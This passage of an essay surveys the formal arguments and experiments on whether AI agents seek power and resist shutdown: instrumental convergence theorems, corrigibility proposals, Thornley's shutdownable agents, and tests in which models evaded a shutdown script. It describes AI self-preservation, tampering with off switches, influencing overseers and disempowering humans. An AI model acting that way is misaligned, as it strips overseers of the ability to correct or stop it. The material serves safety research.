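Bales points out another gap in the argument, which is that no money pump supports continuity. The closest thing to one doesn't guarantee a loss. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. That is odd, but the agent lowers its risk of disaster each time it pays.

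This helps optimists, because the simplest kind of absolute limit violates continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes weighting shutdown instructions infinitely more heavily than any task. However, an agent with such weights might use all its resources to reduce an already tiny risk of disobedience. Barrington's rounding avoids that problem but violates independence, and there are money pumps against agents that violate independence.

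Even where a money pump exists, Bales doubts that developers or competition would remove every weakness. To exploit one, someone has to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. A swindler can usually do better by giving the AI false information, which works on perfect maximizers too. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation, and the effort might be more useful for making the AI good at something else. Company boards survive in highly competitive markets although majority voting can make their preferences circular. If Alice ranks three plans $Z, X, Y$, Bob ranks them $X, Y, Z$ and Carol ranks them $Y, Z, X$, the board prefers $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ to $Z$ and $Z$ to $X$.

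An AI with inconsistent preferences may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and could build a successor that instead prefers $A$ to $C$. The successor would give up resources to get $A$ instead of $C$, an outcome the present AI considers worse. This counts against Omohundro's expectation that self-improvement will make an agent's goals consistent.

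Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push AIs towards behaving more like maximizers, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that there is a pressure rather than a necessity. No theorem establishes how strong this pressure is, because it depends on how AIs are trained and what they are used for.

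### Everything maximizes something

Suppose, though, that a superintelligence did maximize expected utility. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), pointed out that this alone would reveal nothing about what it does. Take any policy at all, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

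The policy maximizes $U$ because it earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching. The pizza customer maximizes one that rewards going in circles, and Barrington's agent maximizes one that rewards exactly what it does with the revolver.

The pizza customer seems foolish only if we assume, as the informal argument does, that the customer cares about which slice ends up on the plate and not about the swapping. If utility can depend on an agent's own actions, the claim that capable agents maximize utility is trivial, and a utility function can include a rule against deceiving people as easily as any other goal. The claim has content if utility depends only on outcomes, but the argument then depends on the unstated assumptions that the agent cares only about outcomes and can rank any two of them.

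Defenders can support the first assumption by pointing to training. Reinforcement learning often scores an AI on its results, and a policy that gives up resources only to end up where it started will score poorly. This is a good reason to expect AIs with strong preferences about outcomes. But developers can also score how an AI gets its results. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which sides with the critics Thornley, Bales and Petersen, suggests building tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent only locally and fit no overall utility function.

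The informal argument still holds, but only for an AI that can rank all outcomes and cares about nothing else. Such an AI will treat a limit as an obstacle whenever breaking it leads to an outcome it ranks higher. Intelligence alone doesn't make an AI like that, though training might.

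## Do most goals lead an AI to seek power?

Suppose an AI ranks all outcomes and cares about nothing else. Pessimists think they can predict part of its behaviour even if people don't know which outcomes it ranks highest. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's 2008 claim that drives such as self-protection and acquiring resources are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's more careful version, instrumental convergence, covers only "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

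Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom explained how to count goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a way to count or weight them. Much of the dispute about the theorems is about that choice.

### Power as average achievable value

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published the first formal model in 2016. As Tarsney (2025) describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the model divides the world into regions, and the agent decides how to allocate resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the current allocation produces future resources. An agent that cares about only one region then has a reason to strip the others of resources, since it loses nothing it values. Tarsney objects that such detailed assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about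 a wide range of situations.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general setting, a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. The agent's action in each state determines where it goes next, possibly with some randomness. Rewards depend on the state, and the agent follows an optimal policy, one that earns the highest possible total reward. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience.

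They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best the agent could achieve from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward an optimal agent would receive from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for being in $s$ now, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

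Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. At a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. If it can instead move to any of three states and remain there, it will pick the best one. The best of three rewards averages 3/4, so its power is 3/4.

An agent can be optimal without seeking power. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, yet going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power therefore needs a proof, and the proof needs conditions on the environment.

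### What "most" means

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain the counting with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a nearby ghost and die, or survive and get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
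| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six cases and death in two. You can make such a list from any reward function by rearranging, or permuting, which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues say one option beats another "for most reward functions" if, in every such list, at least as many cases favor the first option as the second.

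"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" includes a theorem about agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if one set of lasting outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

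### Changing the distribution

The simplest case has one shutdown outcome and three others, each with a random reward from the same continuous distribution, independently of the rest. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best. The agent must therefore avoid shutdown to get the best outcome in 3 cases out of 4. With $n$ alternatives the proportion is

$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 99 in 100 if there are 99 of them. The argument never mentions survival instincts or hostility to people, so it answers the optimists who think that only a programmed instinct could make an AI resist.

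The result changes with the distribution, though. Imagine that training makes shutdown fairly attractive, so that its reward is equally likely to be anything from 0.9 to 1, while the other rewards still range from 0 to 1. The chance that shutdown is best becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1} x^{n}\,dx,$$

which is about 86% with three alternatives and 10% with 99. If training always put the reward for shutdown above 1, shutdown would be best every time, however many alternatives there were.

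The odds against shutdown also depend on the alternatives having independent rewards and on the agent caring about later steps. If the agent gives all 99 alternatives the same reward, they count as one, and shutdown is best half the time. If the alternatives all lie beyond a corridor and the agent cares only about its next step, it compares shutdown with the corridor, and shutdown is again best half the time.

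The result reverses if rewards are attached to actions instead of outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. If the rewards are for first actions, the same counting favours the four fatal actions over the safe one by at least four to one. The claim that "most goals" favour survival therefore assumes that goals are about outcomes, which the argument for utility maximization also assumed without saying so.

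Turner and colleagues can reply that their theorem doesn't depend on any one distribution. If a distribution favours shutdown, rearranging it produces others that favour each alternative. But this argument counts every rearrangement equally, and they note that some are likelier in practice because designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that finding reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

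### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems don't follow optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli proved that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough for the result to hold. In the Pac-Man example, a way of making decisions is retargetable if every reward function that leads it to choose death has $n$ rearrangements that lead it to survive, with no rearrangement counted twice. At least $n$ times as many reward functions then lead to survival as to death. A player that always chooses death, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable.

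A player that ignores the rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the theorem, because it survives two times in three. So an agent can "tend to seek power" in this sense without wanting anything, as long as it is alive in most of the outcomes it might pick.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents. This is reasonable, since people want training methods that can teach many tasks. DQN, an early game-playing system, explored so poorly that it never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of rewards could redirect it to another room. A later system, Go-Explore, explored much better and could probably pursue many different goals in the game. But a method that could produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions won't necessarily do so for the ones developers choose.

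Turner also came to doubt that reward functions describe what trained AIs want. A footnote in the 2022 paper cites Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", which argues that rewards shape a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. If that is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained AIs might have. The 2019 paper had already cautioned that its results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

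Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close this gap by considering only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

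In their theorem, the agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so any rearrangement of those rewards is also compatible with training. If there are $n$ new states that a sufficiently patient agent could keep returning to, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

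This is closer to how people build AIs, but it still needs strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves. One is that rewards are never negative. If shutting down gives a reward of -5 once, and carrying on gives -1 at each of ten steps, shutdown is better, and swapping the two rewards makes it better still. A more doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from all the compatible ones. A network usually treats a new situation much like the most similar ones it has seen, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the end of the level. The theorem describes what to expect if training leaves an AI's goals in new situations completely undetermined, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

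### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the pessimists' premise that a superintelligence's desires might as well be random, and asks what would follow. Gallow assumes that how much the AI likes each possible way the world could go has the same expected value. How much it actually likes each one is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount, and is independent of how much it likes the others. The description of a world includes which act the AI chose, so the AI can also care about the act itself.

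Under these assumptions, when an AI chooses between two one-off acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. An AI that must either keep calculating digits of $\pi$ or wipe out humanity is as likely to prefer one as the other. Resources would often be useful to an AI that had them, but getting them means giving up other things, and random desires may place any value on those things. Gallow gives the example that being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's aims, but becoming one isn't worth the time it would take.

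Gallow does find some biases when the AI makes a series of choices. Suppose a new prize becomes available each day for five days, and the game ends when the AI takes one. If the AI is equally likely to want any of the prizes most, it should wait on the first day in four cases out of five, by the same arithmetic as in the shutdown example. An AI is also somewhat biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can choose between $a$ and $b$ if it keeps them, but would choose $a$ if it changed them. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If its ratings of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it will prefer to keep its desires two times in three.

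The remaining bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results gets a rating close to the average, because good and bad results cancel out. An act with one certain result can get a very high or very low rating, so it is more often the best when there are several acts to choose from.

None of these biases is the same as wanting to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. An AI with random desires will probably play, because playing leaves more choices open. Keeping options open can therefore conflict with staying alive, but the example depends on the safe option also ending the game. A real AI that declined to play would usually still have plenty of choices.

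Gallow also points out that a more likely choice can still be unlikely. Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

An obvious objection is that the ratings shouldn't be independent, because an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow asked anyone who disliked this way of assigning probabilities what they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that most goals favour power.

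### Power that helps with any goal

Tarsney's approach avoids settling on a single distribution. It requires only that the distribution treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function, and give no chance to an agent that is indifferent to everything. A "random agent" is one that maximizes a utility function from any such distribution. Tarsney then separates three strengths of convergence. When one position gives more power than another, convergence is

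- *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other,
- *strict* if it is more likely to choose it, and
- *absolute* if it is practically certain to choose it.

Power here is the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If position A offers every lottery that B offers and some others too, convergence on A is strict, meaning that the agent never does worse by choosing A and does better under some utility functions. If A also lets the agent shift a little probability in any direction from every lottery in B, convergence is absolute, because any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can improve on the best lottery in B. Such an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get A.

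These results are simple, but they cover some of Bostrom's examples. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcomes as its destruction. Survival therefore offers at least as many lotteries as destruction, and usually more. Similarly, an agent with free information can always ignore it. The results apply less well to money and computing power, because these don't help with every possible goal.

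But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will do. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In position A, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with probability 1/9. In position B, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving each of the others with 1/12.

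An agent that only wants to avoid one terrible outcome prefers A, where it is certain to succeed, to B, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers B, where its chance is 3/12, to A, where it is 1/9. Nobody can say which position random agents tend to prefer without knowing more about how their goals arise.

Tarsney thinks this matters less if an AI could get close to absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximizer would find that attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. In a world with many strong rivals, where attempts to gain power are risky, the theorems are much less predictive.

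This is a qualified defence. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have random goals, and allows that an AI might dislike seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce another's. If everyone in a group will accept whatever pizza toppings anyone suggests, each person has absolute power over the pizza. The theorems don't show when an AI that wanted power would have to take it from people.

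### Would they seek it to a catastrophic degree?

Tarsney's results support the claim that power would help with many goals and, for some choices, the claim that agents would pursue it. Thorstad argues that the theorems leave out the third and strongest claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may want power without wanting to destroy every rival country, because it also cares at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

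Thorstad has three main objections to Turner and colleagues. The first is that their proofs are mostly about avoiding shutdown. An AI that was already trying to disempower people would resist shutdown, but this doesn't explain why it would try to disempower them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

In another objection, developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the AI can move around freely and count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 900 states and there are 99 outcomes elsewhere, the counting argument implies that about 90% of goals favour Dreamland. Dreamland would then be an easy solution to the danger. If the implication is wrong because a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states was never a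 good guide to what the AI would do.

The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. A superintelligence with even moderately good training might be just as unlikely to end up with the opposite values.

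The best answer to Thorstad is to stop measuring power by counting states. Dreamland has more states than the outside world, but it lacks the outside world's options, so it isn't more powerful in Tarsney's stricter senses, which don't allow relabelling. An AI that wants to cure a disease isn't helped by 900 states in which it counts sheep. But if it stays in the world, it can still do whatever it could have done before, including nothing. The Dreamland objection therefore doesn't refute this form of instrumental convergence.

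The objection about rearranged values also has a partial answer. The rearrangements represent how little people know about the AI's goals, not the AI's psychology, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes this uncertainty only about what training leaves open. Thorstad is right that training may leave much less open than the theorem assumes, so evidence about how AIs generalize could do more to settle the question than another theorem.

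Clark argues, without counting goals, that if a goal takes time to achieve and people might override it, anything that makes an override less likely improves the expected result. This applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in having people correct its mistakes. The argument also bears on Thorstad's comparison with robbery. Caring about people's welfare gives an AI a reason not to harm them, but Clark points out that it could avoid harming anyone and still make sure they never used their power to override it. People could then lose control to an AI that cared about their welfare, unless it also valued leaving them in charge.

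Combined with Tarsney's point about near-absolute power, this makes the third claim plausible for an AI with a fixed goal, little regard for human control, and an easy and reliable way to take over. It doesn't show that many intelligent agents would be like that. Thorstad says that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could achieve it, and training might give an AI the same attitude. None of the theorems estimates what an AI would lose or risk by trying to take over, and Clark concedes that the argument establishes only an incentive, because the AI will still weigh those downsides against what it would gain.

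## Will an AI with goals resist being switched off?

The theorems about power mostly concern goals picked at random, but designers choose the goal and could try to write one under which the AI accepts shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried several simple ways of doing this in *Corrigibility* (2015), and none of them worked.

### What corrigibility requires

Their definition of corrigibility has four parts. A corrigible agent:

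- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent with no reason to resist being switched off than keep the agent's normal goal and add a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour. They argue that an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for a way to do it that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

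The shutdown problem is a small version of the problem of designing an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The designer has to find a utility function under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

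### Compensating the agent

Suppose that running is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 1, and disabling the button costs 2. If the agent is sure that someone will press the button, disabling it yields 8 and leaving it alone yields 1, so the agent disables it. If the chance of a press is $p$, leaving the button alone is worth

$$10(1-p) + 1p = 10 - 9p,$$

which is below 8 when $p$ is above 2/9. The agent therefore resists once it thinks a press is more than about 22% likely.

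If the designer made shutdown more attractive by raising its value to 15, the agent would give up 2 to get its own button pressed, because 13 is better than 10. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will give something up to prevent a press if the value of shutdown is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful to get people to press it.

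In this example, any value from 8 to 12 is safe, but only because tampering lowers the agent's payoff by 2. As that penalty shrinks, the safe range narrows towards exactly 10, and the penalty might be very small for a superintelligence. The right value also changes when the value of running changes. If the agent wins a lottery and running becomes worth 1,000, it has a reason to resist again.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator, and suggested making the AI indifferent so that it would have no reason to seize the detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives compensation whenever someone presses the button:

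$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

Here $a$ is the agent's first action, $U_N$ is its normal utility function, and $U_S$ is one that rewards shutting down properly. In the example, the compensation is $10 - 1 = 9$, which raises the value of shutdown to 10. Disabling the button still yields only 8, so the agent leaves it alone. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any utility to change the chance that the button is pressed.

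Unfortunately, the agent also has no reason to repair the button. Suppose the button is broken and mending it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent does nothing, it gets 10. If it mends the button, it gets 9.9 whether it keeps running or is shut down, because the compensation makes the two outcomes equal. So it leaves the button broken. For the same reason, it won't give up any utility to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because the same compensation removes both the motive to resist shutdown and the motive to keep the button working.

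The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange plans. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about the effects of actions might solve this.

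### Learners that ignore interruptions

A year later, MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) announced a more optimistic result, a proof by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that some learning agents will not learn to prevent people from interrupting them. The worry was that a robot that loses reward whenever someone presses a red button would learn to disable the button.

Whether a robot learns to avoid being interrupted depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose its route passes a door where an operator stops it half the time. The rest of the route earns 10 if the operator doesn't stop the robot and 0 otherwise. The standard algorithm Sarsa estimates the value of going to the door from what the robot actually did next, so its estimate is about 5, and the robot may learn to avoid the door. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the best available next action instead,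 so its estimate is 10, as if the operator had never intervened. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

This result refutes the claim that every reward-seeking agent will learn to resist. But in the model, an interruption means that the operator temporarily takes over the agent's choices, and the agent then carries on. If the button puts the agent into a state where it can never receive reward again, the best next action there has zero value, and Q-learning includes that loss in its estimates like any other. An agent that doesn't take interruptions into account also has no reason to repair a broken button.

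### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved similar results for a wider class of agents, which can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The first theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
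- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- Moving probability between outcomes it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one.

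That is not very surprising given the conditions. The second theorem adds more, because it limits how often an agent that can rank any two options can lack a preference about the button. Thornley's example is an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer. It could have a short life or a long one and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to tamper with the button.

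The third theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to tamper. To be useful, an agent must be patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. If it doesn't mind an extra step in which it discovers nothing, it must also prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 facts followed by immediate shutdown. So it would give up those 50 facts to stay on, and a more patient agent would give up more.

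The third condition seems the easiest to break, since developers could train an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. The agent could hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against shutdown, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Developers could train against each trick they thought of, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or just a list of forbidden tricks. This worry about current training methods is reasonable, but none of the three theorems proves it.

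### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's remedy drops the assumption that the agent can rank any two options. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to shutdown. An agent that likes paperclips would prefer a long life with many paperclips to an equally long one with few. It would have no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips each contained.

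In Thornley's terms, having no preference means choosing at random, so such an agent might seem likely to choose at random whether to resist. Thornley replies that outside simple games, no action guarantees how long the agent will run. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every length, and only the probabilities differ. Thornley then assumes that a competent agent won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference among. Someone with no favourite ice cream, for example, wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour.

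Here is Thornley's example of a misaligned agent that only wants paperclips:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each possible length of its life. Allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip than resisting does, whether its life is short or long, so it allows shutdown.

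Thornley derives a further rule for choices that are better at one length and worse at another. The agent adds up the utility it expects at each length, without weighting the lengths by their probabilities. Say it can earn its user \$1 now or \$3 at the next step. The first option totals $1 + 1 = 2$ across the two lengths and the second $0 + 3 = 3$, so the agent can still invest.

But an agent following the same rule will sometimes resist. Suppose that if it resisted and survived, it would take this as evidence of its own power and expect to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then totals $0 + 10$, against $1 + 3$ for not resisting, so it resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed. That may be right, but it makes safety depend on what the agent believes about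 itself.

This agent won't give anything up to make shutdown either less or more likely. Like the compensated agent, it would not repair a broken shutdown button. Thornley deliberately aims only for agents that allow shutdown, not for the rest of corrigibility.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can produce the basic pattern of preferences. The agents collect coins in small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid 32 times with no memory of earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length of time before shutdown. With two possible lengths and the training setting used for these agents, repeating the first choice in round two multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick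 a length at random and then collect the best coins it can in that time.

The training carried over to new grids. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often, the agents scored about 0.75, while conventionally trained ones scored 0. Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model on written descriptions of such choices. In 1,000 new cases it chose the shorter life 564 times and the longer one 436 times, always taking the best coin for that length.

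They then gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so would bring a higher expected reward but reduce oversight, while the alternative was better at each length. The conventionally trained model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the new one 47%. This is a large drop, but Thornley's theory predicts a figure near zero, and a model choosing at random would influence the overseer about 50% of the time. The training may have taught the model to randomize without teaching it to avoid resistance that is worse at each length. Cullen and colleagues leave testing for the second behavior to future work.

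### Ranking the objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, attributes the problem to the use of a single reward. Nayebi considers environments in which shutdown gives no reward from then on, some catastrophes give a small reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. Nayebi proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such environment. The result depends mostly on the assumptions about these environments, because they make tampering give more reward per step than anything the designer can offer.

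Nayebi's alternative has five objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision before acting.
2. Preserve access to the off switch.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that are hard to reverse.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, an agent with these objectives waits for the person, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those limits. If the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly, its chance of failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

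The agent adds up the objectives with weights so unequal that no gain on the lower-ranked ones could make up for not waiting. The total is still a single number, so the agent avoids the impossibility result because of what the objectives reward and because the one-round game has no action for tampering with rewards, not because there are several objectives.

This makes the agent less independent, since it waits for permission whenever it can. The definitions are also open to the objection that Soares and colleagues made to penalties. The third objective concerns only whether each statement is true, so an agent with a badly specified task could pick the true statements most likely to win approval. The second, as Nayebi writes it, penalizes any change in the chance that the switch works, so repairing a broken switch would count against the agent as much as breaking a working one.

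An obedient agent can still do harm if people give it bad instructions. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other. To get both, Nayebi borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023): the person must switch the agent off whenever that would be better, and an immediate shutdown must do no harm on average.

### Does it matter that someone asked?

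Thorstad (2026), who also criticized the theorems about power, thinks this literature has overlooked the simple difference between what an agent prefers unconditionally and what it prefers once it has been told to do something. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but given that its owner has told it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. On Thorstad's reading, Thornley's first theorem describes an AI's unconditional preferences, before anyone has asked it to stop.

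A request to shut down could change what an AI does because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, especially if people explain their reasons. This is the idea behind the off-switch game. The request also makes resisting an act of disobedience, and an AI that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to that. Such an AI fails Thornley's third condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thorstad accepts that AIs will not always do what people want, but says it is a big step from there to an AI that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop.

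This is a good objection to using the theorem as a prediction, but it doesn't remove the problem that Soares and colleagues found. Suppose an agent obeys every request, and it values running at 10 and obeying a request to shut down at 1. It would give up as much as 9 in value to avoid receiving the request, for example by hiding whatever would have prompted it. Thorstad's dog might likewise learn to eat things when its owner isn't looking. An AI that regards requests as useful information would have less reason to do this, but then its safety depends on how much it trusts people's judgement. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI built to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It might learn from people which drugs they enjoy most and still resist their attempts to stop it drugging them.

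Thorstad also objects that Thornley's remedy makes agents perform worse. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life or one worth 4 in a long life. A conventional agent takes the 4, while one that chooses evenly between the lengths averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. The loss grows without limit as the second coin becomes more valuable, though with two equally likely lengths it never exceeds half that coin's value. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Whether the remedy is worth the loss depends on how likely AIs are to resist being switched off without it.

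### What models do when told to stop

The most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance that Thorstad found is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

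Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% with the added instruction to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, but it fell to 2% with an instruction that shutdown took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested three leading models in a follow-up. Resistance disappeared when they explained that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A wish to survive should have made resistance more likely under threat of replacement, so the original behaviour looks more like confusion about which instruction mattered most.

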